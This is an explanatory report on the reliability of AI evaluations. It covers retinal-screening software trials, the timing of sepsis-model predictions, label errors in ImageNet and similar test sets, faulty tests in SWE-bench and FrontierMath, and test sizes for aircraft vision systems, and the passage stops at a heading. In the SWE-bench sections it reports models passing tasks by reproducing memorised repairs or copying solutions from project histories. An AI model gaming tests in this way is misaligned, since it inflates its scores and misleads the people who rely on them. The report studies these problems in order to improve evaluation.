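The researchers invited 25 companies to submit their software within 15 months, and eight took part. Google and Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, were among those that did not. According to the study's *Supplementary appendix*, one reason companies gave for withdrawing was a lack of confidence that their product would do well on these data. The eight that stayed may therefore be better than the market as a whole.

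The vendors' software ran on a secure server that the companies could not access. Clinic staff had removed names and other identifying details from the photographs, and the researchers stored the grades, ages and ethnic groups separately. The researchers also state that no developer had trained a system on these photographs. This assurance is particularly important for NEC, one of the eight companies, because it also supplies the screening service's record-keeping software.

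An independent test is much less useful if the results are anonymous. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, describe a 2021 American test of seven retinal systems from five companies. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and the results were worse than the vendors had reported from their own evaluations. The vendors had asked for anonymity, so hospitals could not tell which products had performed poorly. Cleland and colleagues, who include several of the London researchers, want to admit only companies that agree in advance to be named in the published results. They also want evaluators to set the required performance before the test and to repeat the test when new versions appear.

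### Results for the eight systems

The sensitivities in the next table leave out visits that the graders found ungradable. The last column covers all visits.

| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | False positive rate, no visible disease | Share of all visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
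| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

The NHS considers a human grader's sensitivity for referable disease adequate if it is above 85%. Six systems exceeded this threshold, while MONA and Retmarker fell just short. The systems differed mainly in their sensitivity on R1M1 visits, which ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. On R2 visits, every system's sensitivity was at least 96.7%.

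Lowering one system's threshold raises both its sensitivity and its false positive rate, but a system with higher sensitivity than another does not always have a higher false positive rate. EyeArt detected more referable disease than Eyecheckup with about half the false positive rate, so on these figures a screening service would have little reason to choose Eyecheckup. NEC's sensitivity for referable disease was half a percentage point higher than EyeArt's, a difference of roughly 120 visits, but NEC flagged about 46,000 more visits without visible disease.

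The false positive rate also depends on what the software is supposed to find. A flag in this study means the system detected some retinopathy, however mild, or could not assess the photographs. The systems flagged between 44.1% and 96.6% of R1M0 visits. These flags are correct if the software is supposed to find any retinopathy, but they are false positives if it is supposed to find only referable disease. Counting them as false positives raises the range of false positive rates from 4.3–61.4% to 13.5–69.5%.

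The same definition complicates the comparison with human graders. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as primary graders on R2 and R3. Primary graders recognised 95.8% of proliferative visits as referable, and every system flagged at least that share. However, the graders recorded at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of these visits. Recording any retinopathy is the closer equivalent of a system's flag, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded the graders' rate on that measure. Since the reference standard also favours the graders, the evidence for rough parity on severe disease is stronger than the evidence that the software is superior.

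The researchers also checked how serious the misses were. They examined the cases each system failed to flag among 18,887 visits with referable disease in which the patient still had good eyesight. Depending on the system, these included 5 to 24 urgent and 6 to 56 other hospital referrals for retinopathy. In most of the missed cases, the service had only asked the patient to come back for new photographs within six months. This is reassuring, although under the proposed arrangement those patients would wait at least a year.

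### What the false positive rates mean for the graders' workload

At present, a primary grader reads the photographs from every visit. MONA has the lowest false positive rate and NEC the highest, and the next table shows how much reading each system would leave for human graders. The figures for photographs assume the study's average of about 5.8 per visit.

| | MONA | NEC |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, no visible disease | 4.3% | 61.4% |
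| Flagged visits without visible disease | about 5,700 | about 80,800 |
| Photographs from those visits | about 33,000 | about 468,000 |
| All flagged visits | 45,860 | 147,957 |
| Photographs from all flagged visits | about 266,000 | about 857,000 |
| Referable visits not flagged | about 3,900 | about 320 |
| Proliferative visits not flagged | about 60 | about 10 |

The first false positive rate leaves graders with 33,000 photographs of eyes in which they will find nothing, and the second leaves them with 468,000. Counting all flagged visits, MONA would cut primary graders' visits by 77% and NEC by just over a quarter. But MONA would miss about 3,600 more referable visits than NEC over the two years.

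The mix of cases reaching graders would also change. Nearly half of the visits MONA flags are referable, compared with about one in six for NEC. This difference could affect how much graders come to rely on a flag.

A screening service can adjust either set of figures. Its staff already test each patient's eyesight, so they could send a visit to a grader if the software flags it or if the patient's eyesight is 6/12 or worse (roughly half as sharp as normal). With this rule, all eight systems exceed 85% sensitivity. For MONA, graders would read about 25,000 more visits and find roughly 950 more with referable disease. Six of the systems also have a second approved threshold, designed for more severe disease, that produces fewer false alarms.

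Members of the research team had earlier estimated that this kind of triage could save the NHS £8–10 million a year. They based that figure on older, less accurate software, and Rudnicka and colleagues want a new estimate that compares the systems.

### Results by age and ethnic group

A system trained mostly on one population may work less well on others, partly because retinal pigment varies and affects the photographs. North East London is a good place to check this, since 32% of the visits in the study were by White patients, 17% by Black patients and 39% by South Asian patients.

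The researchers wanted the lower end of the confidence interval for proliferative disease to differ by no more than one percentage point between the three main ethnic groups, and calculated that this required 200,000 visits. Even so, the test contained only 374 visits by Black patients with proliferative disease, and 51 by patients under 30 of any ethnic group.

For severe disease, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups, though by up to seven for the oldest patients. False positive rates varied much more. The next table gives these rates for three of the systems at visits without visible disease.

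| System | White | Black | South Asian | Aged 30–44 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 50.3% | 32.6% | 32.5% | 18.9% | 63.2% |
| EyeArt | 23.2% | 36.2% | 24.9% | 17.3% | 46.4% |
| MONA | 2.6% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 7.7% |

DRISTi raised false alarms most often for White patients, and EyeArt for Black patients. The White patients were older on average, which may explain part of DRISTi's result. Age cannot explain EyeArt's result, because EyeArt also flagged older people more often but had its lowest false-alarm rate among White patients. MONA's false-alarm rates were low for everyone, but the rate for Black patients was two and a half times the rate for White patients.

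In a press statement, *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* (2025), Moorfields Eye Hospital, where one of the study's leaders works, reported that the algorithms "performed consistently well across different ethnicity groups". This is accurate for the detection of severe disease but too generous for false alarms, at least for DRISTi and EyeArt. Under the proposed arrangement, differences in false positive rates between groups mainly affect the graders' workload. They would matter more to patients if a health service let the software refer people to hospital directly.

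Human graders also perform less well on older patients. Over eight years in two London screening services, primary graders recognised 99.4% of cases of active proliferative disease as referable in patients under 30, but only 91.7% in patients aged 75 and over. Rudnicka and colleagues think poor photographs are the likely reason, since older people more often have cataracts or small pupils. The software flags many older patients, in some cases only because it could not assess the photograph. In other cases, it may have found disease that the primary grader missed, because the labels are probably least reliable for the patients whose eyes are hardest to photograph.

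### Reference standards with more imaging or more graders

IDx-DR is an American system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor checking the photographs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it in primary care clinics in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). The system used two photographs of each eye, while a specialist reading centre determined the correct answers from more imaging than the system received. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the trial found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a false positive rate of 9.3% among 900 patients. The US regulator authorised IDx-DR in April 2018.

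DRISTi's sensitivity in London was also 87.2%, but this figure measures agreement with graders who read the same photographs as the software. If disease lay outside the photographs, the test did not count it as a miss. IDx-DR was compared with a reading centre that had additional imaging and could find such disease. IDx-DR's sensitivity is therefore better evidence of how much of the disease in patients' eyes a system detects.

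The extra imaging takes time with every patient, so a screening service could hardly do it for 200,000 visits. The trial was also less independent than the London study, because its authors included staff of IDx, the developer. The company that now owns IDx-DR did not take part in the London study, so IDx-DR has not been compared with the other eight systems on those patients.

*Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a study in Tanzania led by the International Centre for Eye Health. It used the same kind of photographs as the London study, but more than one person appears to have graded each of them. The researchers identified 26 systems and tested the four that met their criteria and whose makers agreed to open publication, using 2,068 photographs of 689 people. Graders from the English screening programme provided the reference grades, and a senior grader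 settled disagreements. This procedure is more likely to correct a single grader's miss, but it would be impractical for a million photographs.

Three of the four companies had also taken part in London. The sensitivities in the next table include cases with ungradable photographs, so the London figures are lower than those given earlier. Both false positive rates are for people without referable disease.

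| System | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | False positive rate, London | False positive rate, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 19.1% | 29.7% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 13.5% | 23.2% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three in London and the lowest in Tanzania. The Tanzanian study was too small to show which system was best, but with 379 referable cases its sensitivities are uncertain by only three or four percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The cameras, software versions or thresholds may have differed. The patients did differ, as 55% of those in Tanzania had referable disease, compared with about 12% of the visits in London. A product chosen from the London table alone might therefore perform worse than expected elsewhere.

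The fourth system, SELENA+, had a sensitivity of 91.8% and missed one of the 93 people with proliferative disease. The other three missed none, which is better than their 96% to 97% in London. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a system with a true sensitivity of 97% would find all 93 only about 6% of the time.

### The Epic sepsis model and the timing of predictions

A retinal photograph and its label describe the eye at a single moment. Many medical predictions concern something that develops over days, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the tester then has to decide which predictions to count. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that repeatedly calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's records so that staff can act early.

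In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently evaluated the model and found that it performed substantially worse than the developer had reported. Cleland and colleagues cite this study as evidence of a gap between what vendors claim and what users experience. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later showed that the model's measured performance depends on whether the tester counts predictions made after treatment has begun.

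This effect can be large. Suppose that 100 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 40 of them before a doctor suspects anything, flags another 40 after the doctor has ordered tests and antibiotics, and misses the other 20. Sensitivity is 80% if the tester counts every flag, but 40% if the tester counts only flags before treatment. The labels are correct in both calculations, but the second is much closer to what a hospital wants to know, because a warning is of little use to a doctor who is already treating the patient.

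Late predictions are also easier to get right because the patient's record may already contain an order for antibiotics. A model that reads the record can raise its score because of that order, so the score partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The London test did not have this problem because the software received only the photographs, not the graders' decisions.

To test a sepsis model, the tester therefore has to record who had sepsis, when it began and when staff first acted on a suspicion of it. The tester also has to decide before the test how early a prediction must come to count.

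## ImageNet and SWE-bench: test sets whose answers are wrong

Nobody knows how many of the London eye-screening labels are wrong, because nobody re-examined a sample of them. Researchers have checked several public test sets in this way. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten test sets of images, text and sound that researchers had long used to compare models. The best known is ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "tick" and "scorpion". On average across the ten test sets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

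Two of the collections contain about 10 million and 50 million items, far too many for people to check one by one. Northcutt and colleagues therefore had a program pick out suspicious labels and paid people to check those.

### How confident learning finds suspect labels

The program uses a method called confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, had described two years earlier. It needs the recorded labels and a model that estimates, for each item, the probability of every class. It then works in five steps:

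1. Predict. Divide the data into, say, four parts, train the model on three and have it predict the fourth, then rotate until every item has a prediction. A model already fitted to a wrong label might simply repeat it.
2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the model gives to images labelled "dog".
3. Count. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the presumed true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the item out. Enter the counts in a table, with recorded labels as rows and presumed true classes as columns.
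4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that label. The cells where row and column differ now estimate the number of label errors.
5. Rank all items by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. Flag the lowest-ranked items, as many as step 4 estimated.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". If the model gives an image labelled "fox" a probability of 0.85 for "dog", the method counts it as a dog mislabelled as a fox. If the model instead gives 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fox", neither class reaches its threshold and the method leaves the image out of the count. A cruder method that used only the model's most probable class would count it as an error. Separate thresholds help because models are often more confident about some classes than about others.

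If the method counts 600 of 1,000 images labelled "fox" as foxes and 40 as dogs, and leaves out the other 360, step 4 raises the estimate of dogs mislabelled as foxes from 40 to about 62 (40 × 1,000 ÷ 640).

The 2019 paper proves that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if each item has one true class, the model's probabilities are not too far off, and the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. The last condition means that a blurred photo of a dog is no more likely to get the wrong label than a sharp one. Real data seldom meet all three conditions, so people have to check the labels the program flags.

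### Error rates in ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw the recorded label and the alternative the model predicted, and chose one of them, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. In the two largest collections, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

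| Collection | Content | Items | Flagged | Share of checked items confirmed as errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
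| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |

These rates are minimums because they exclude errors among the items that the program did not flag. To estimate how many errors it missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, one flagged and one unflagged from each class where possible. They judged 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled. Since 89% of ImageNet is unflagged, the missed errors add about 14 percentage points, raising the estimate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%.

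### What wrong labels do to a score

Take a test with two possible answers, such as "disease" and "no disease". A model is right on a share *a* of the items, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong. If the model's mistakes are independent of the labellers', its output matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong, because with only two answers two wrong ones must agree. Therefore:

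measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A model that is right 99% of the time (*a* = 99%) scores 96.06% when 3% of the labels are wrong (*e* = 3%). A second model that is right 97% of the time scores 94.18%. The gap narrows from 2 points to 1.88 because this kind of label error multiplies every gap by 1 − 2*e*. The better model still scores higher, but even a perfect model would score only 97%.

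The effect is much larger if one looks at failures. On 10,000 items, the first model's results divide as follows:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 9,603 (match) | 297 (mismatch) |
| Model wrong | 97 (mismatch) | 3 (match) |

The test produces 394 failures, and three quarters of them are caused by wrong labels. A tester who knew *e* exactly could calculate the true accuracy from the score, but small uncertainties in *e* make the result unreliable. A score of 96.06% implies a true failure rate of 2% if *e* is 2%, and of about 0.04% if *e* is 3.9%.

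A safety claim usually concerns failures much rarer than these. If a manufacturer claims that a model fails at most once in 10,000 cases, and 3% of the test labels are wrong, a tester would expect about 300 mismatches from wrong labels for each one from a real failure. Even one wrong label in 10,000 would double the apparent failure rate. Label errors must therefore be much rarer than the failures the claim is about, or people must investigate every mismatch. Even MNIST, which has the cleanest labels of the ten collections, has a known error rate above one in 1,000.

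### Models that learn the labellers' mistakes

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the labellers', but the same people or procedure often label both the training and test data. If labellers regularly call one kind of spider a tick, the model can learn the same mistake, which the test then counts as correct. The next table compares the first model above with one that is just as accurate on correctly labelled items but has learned most of the labellers' errors. The label error rate is again 3%.

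| | Independent model | Model that learned the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on rightly labelled items | 99% | 99% |
| Repeats the wrong label on mislabelled items | 1% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 99.00% | 96.33% |
| Measured accuracy | 96.06% | 98.73% |

A developer who trusted the scores would choose the worse model. In a two-class test, the score is too high whenever the model repeats more than half of the wrong labels.

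Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in ImageNet. Correcting the whole test set hardly changed the ranking of 34 models, but the ranking changed a lot on the 1,428 images for which most workers preferred the alternative label. On those images, ResNet-18 rose from last place under the original labels to first under the corrected ones, with 82% right, while the much larger NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, with 66%. NASNet-large had predicted the original, wrong label on 20% of the images, the highest share of any model, and ResNet-18 had done so on 7%, the lowest.

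The ranking on the whole test set barely changed because these mislabelled images make up only about 3% of it, once the unresolved cases are left out. Northcutt and colleagues raised that share by removing correctly labelled images at random, and calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share reached 9%. They suggest that smaller models may be the better choice where labels are poor.

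The evidence for that advice is rather weak. A ResNet-50 model had proposed every corrected label, which favours models that make similar guesses. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries came 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels, and size cannot explain that difference. A repetition of the experiment on CIFAR-10 used only 18 images. Northcutt and colleagues do not claim to know whether the large models learned mistakes from the training labels or developers had tuned them too closely to the test set.

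### SWE-bench: tests that reject correct programs

Many different programs can fix the same bug, so a programming task has no single correct output to use as a label. Testers can instead run the program and check what it does with a set of software tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, does this with problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair. Without seeing the tests, it must change the code so that the failing tests pass and everything that used to work still does.

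Some of the original tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It returned to that set in February 2026, after the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

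They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16.4% of the full set, and some of the other 362 may be faulty too. The 59.4% is a poor guide to the fault rate among those 362, because OpenAI had picked the problems that models tended to fail.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description, so a working repair with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. For example, engineers had fixed three bugs at once in a function from a mathematics library. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

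If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. The repairs are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. A model that has memorised the original repair can pass an unfair test that a competent newcomer would fail. This inflates its score, just as learning the labellers' mistakes inflates an image model's score.

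An audit of the problems that models fail cannot find tests that are too weak, because models pass those. OpenAI also looked for weak tests when it examined SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewing their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, judged 249 to be broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks, though the 445 unflagged tasks did not get the same scrutiny. OpenAI's estimate is about 30%.

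The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes may be incomplete repairs that weak tests let through. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Models may also have passed broken tasks by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

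OpenAI sells coding models that these benchmarks rank, so an independent check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post whose author audited the entire set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The estimate excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two estimates would fall to roughly 23% and 25%, near the top of the post's range.

### FrontierMath: wrong answers to hard problems

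Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors, even though a problem can have one exact answer that a program can check. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of original problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, had mathematicians review each problem, and then had a random subsample reviewed again. About one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI later estimated the figure at 7% for the original release, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

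Both estimates were far too low. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The new version has 338 problems. Models scored higher on it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but their ranking stayed much the same.

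The early reviewers probably found few errors because the problems are hard. A reviewer can see in seconds that a photograph shows no tick, but may need days to find a slip in a long calculation. A second review catches only the errors that the reviewer has the time and skill to find. Models that can now solve such problems make it possible to locate suspicious answers with less effort.

Questions can be wrong as well as answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models correctly solved a sample problem as printed, but the printed version was not the one its author intended. In another case, the program that checked the answers was faulty.

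The denominators of these audits are easy to confuse:

| Benchmark | Problems in the set | Problems under closer review | Found faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | number not published | 147 | 42% |

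### Whether every item has one right answer

All these error rates depend on what counts as an error, and researchers disagree about how to decide that when labellers give different answers. Confident learning treats disagreement as noise. It assumes that each item has one true class, so if two people give different answers, at least one is mistaken, and more votes or more care should identify the right class. The alternative is to treat disagreement as information about the item. The CIFAR-10H data set, used in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), records how people's answers to CIFAR-10 photographs were distributed. If 60% of people see a cat and 40% a dog, it keeps both numbers instead of recording only "cat".

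Northcutt and colleagues' counts give some support to each view. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, 1,428 were plain mistakes, where most workers agreed on a different label. In another 597 cases, most workers said that both labels fitted, often because the photograph showed two objects and ImageNet allows only one label. Such images make up an even larger share of the 20% estimate. Among the unflagged images that experts reviewed, 9.1% fitted both labels and only 3.2% clearly belonged to the other class.

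In the film reviews, workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 suspected errors. Each label comes from the score the reviewer gave the film, with 7 or more out of 10 counting as positive. A label may therefore record the reviewer's opinion accurately even if readers cannot agree on the tone of the text. Whether such a label is an error depends on whether the test is meant to measure what the reviewer thought or how the review reads.

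For a safety test, it helps to ask what would settle a disagreement between labellers. If two radiologists disagree about a shadow on a scan, a biopsy can show who was right, so the other label can be called an error. No such evidence exists for the earlier example of a person walking beside a bicycle, but a written rule can settle the label. If neither evidence nor a rule can settle the disagreement, using a single label makes the score partly arbitrary, and a distribution of labels describes the item better.

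A three-to-two split among labellers may come from an ambiguous picture or from two careless workers, and the distribution of votes doesn't show which. Engineers also still have to decide whether a car should brake when labellers disagree. They might reasonably require it to brake whenever a substantial minority sees a pedestrian. With only the majority label, they would not have seen that there was a decision to make.

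### Relabelling and its costs

The simplest remedy is to have several people label each item and take the majority answer. If each labeller is wrong on 5% of items, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong on 0.7% and a majority of five on 0.1%. This takes three or five times the labour. Northcutt and colleagues paid workers $1,623 to check 15,620 items, about ten cents each, so checking all 50,000 ImageNet images would have cost roughly $5,000.

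However, people's mistakes are often correlated, and then more votes help much less. One ImageNet picture shows a camel spider but is labelled "tick", and the workers changed the label to "scorpion", which is also wrong. On flagged images that both groups reviewed, workers accepted the model's alternative label 24.7% of the time and experts 17.7%, while experts more often rejected both the original label and the alternative.

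Adjudication deals better with such cases, as it did for the retinal images, but it is slow. The ImageNet experts spent 67 seconds on each image, while the workers spent five. At least two experts judged each image, and they disagreed on 23%, which they discussed as a group. At that pace, judging the entire set would take more than 1,800 hours of expert time, not counting the discussions.

Checking only the items where the model and the label differ saves most of this work but can bias the score. In the example with 10,000 items, reviewers of the independent model would check 394 mismatches and correct 297 labels, raising its score to 99.03%, close to its true accuracy of 99%. For the model that has learned the labellers' mistakes, they would check only 127 mismatches and correct 30 labels. Its score would also rise to 99.03%, although its true accuracy is 96.33%, because reviewers would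 never check the other 270 wrong labels, where its answers match the labels.

A random sample of the matches would reveal the problem. Among 300 of them, reviewers could expect to find about eight wrong labels for the second model and usually none for the first. Confident learning can miss errors in a similar way, since it too depends on a model's disagreement with the labels. It still helps reviewers direct limited effort, as a flagged ImageNet image was 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as an unflagged one. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* reports that the errors it flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised. Keeping the full distribution of answers for each item avoids having to decide which labels are errors, but it requires many answers per item, which few data sets have.

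Safety engineers can include such checks in a safety case. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) outlines how to do this for traffic signs. Confident learning flags suspect test labels, people revise them, and the record becomes evidence. The paper distinguishes between finding errors and estimating how many remain. A list of repaired labels shows effort, but interpreting the test score requires an estimate of the remaining errors, which again requires a random sample.

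Testers can avoid some errors by changing the task when the answer is a program or a proof. OpenAI now favours private problems that experts write for the test and trained reviewers grade, and accepts that this takes more work. Epoch AI has a set of 68 open mathematical problems in which models must write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there is no answer key that could be wrong. Each problem must still be translated into Lean, and Epoch AI warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* that the 18 translations it had an AI system write may contain errors.

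## Neural networks in aircraft: how many labelled tests a safety claim needs

Even when every label in a test set is right, the tester has to decide how many labelled cases are enough. That number depends on how often the system may fail, and aviation's limits are among the lowest. For large aircraft, regulators tolerate a major failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, is about once in a billion flight hours.

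Engineers normally apply these figures to parts that wear out or break. Conventional software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state, so safety standards set no failure rate for it. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, explain that a rate does make sense for a learned model. The model is just as repeatable, but it very probably contains undiscovered faults, and testers can estimate how often real use will trigger them. The rate therefore depends on the inputs the model receives in use as well as on the model itself.

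### A camera that finds the runway

A typical vision landing system has a camera in the aircraft's nose and a neural network that marks the four corners of the runway in each image. Other software uses these corners and the runway's real dimensions to calculate how far the aircraft is from the correct path. If the network detects no runway, the pilots can rely on other instruments or climb away and try again. A wrong answer with high confidence, such as corners placed on a parallel taxiway, is much more dangerous.

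A program can calculate where each corner of the runway should appear in the image. Surveyors have measured the runway's position, satellite positioning with corrections from a ground station gives the aircraft's position to within centimetres, and motion sensors give the camera's direction. But if the direction is wrong by 0.1°, the calculated corner is about 5 m off at a distance of 3 km. If the camera's clock and the satellite receiver's clock differ by 50 milliseconds, the aircraft position matched to each image is 3.5 m off at a speed of 70 m/s.

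People can also mark the corners by hand, which requires no extra equipment on the aircraft. But a distant runway is only a sliver in the image. If each pixel covers 0.015° and the aircraft is descending at the usual angle of 3°, moving a corner up or down by one pixel at a distance of 3 km shifts it by about 15 m along the ground. People also cannot mark a runway hidden in cloud, whereas the calculated label exists even if the image is entirely grey. Testers then have to decide whether "no runway visible" is the right output.

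Once the measuring equipment works, extra labels cost almost nothing, so the main limit is the number of approaches, each of which uses fuel and crew time.

### Tests without a failure

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on one approach, and suppose that the testers fly *n* approaches that are independent of one another and representative of normal use. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below a certain limit, they need enough approaches that a system exactly at the limit would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

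(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table applies it to three limits, assuming one test aircraft flies 20 approaches a day.

| Limit on failures per approach | Approaches needed without a failure | Time for one aircraft |
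|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 411,000 years |

With a hundred aircraft, testers could demonstrate a failure rate of one in 100,000 landings in five months, but one in a billion would still take about 4,100 years. Airlines could instead record ordinary landings with the system switched on but disconnected from the controls. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year worldwide, so even if every flight were included, recording 3 billion landings would take 75 years. By then the camera would be obsolete, and any change to the model during that time would make it unclear whether the earlier landings still counted.

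Aviation limits are set per flight hour, so testers have to convert them to limits per approach. If flights last two hours on average and end with one approach each, a limit of one failure in a billion hours becomes two in a billion approaches. That halves the number of tests needed, which makes no practical difference here.

### Tests with some failures

A test can support a claim even if the system fails a few times. If it fails *k* times, the testers use the chance of *k* or fewer failures instead of the chance of none, and again find the *p* at which this chance is 5%.

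| Failures observed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Approaches needed to show 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 17,000 |

The testers must choose a row before they start. If they extend the test after each failure until the result looks good enough, the chance of passing an unsafe system rises above 5%.

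A test that allows no failures needs the fewest approaches, but it often rejects good systems. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 approaches, a system that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, yet it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 approaches.

Kläs and colleagues work through a larger example, in which a car has to recognise stop signs. The model may miss at most 0.2% of them, and the testers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. They use 100,000 images that all contain a stop sign. The model passes if it misses fewer than 149, or just under 0.15%, which is about a quarter below the limit. If the testers wanted only 95% confidence, it could miss about 175.

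### Why video frames are not independent

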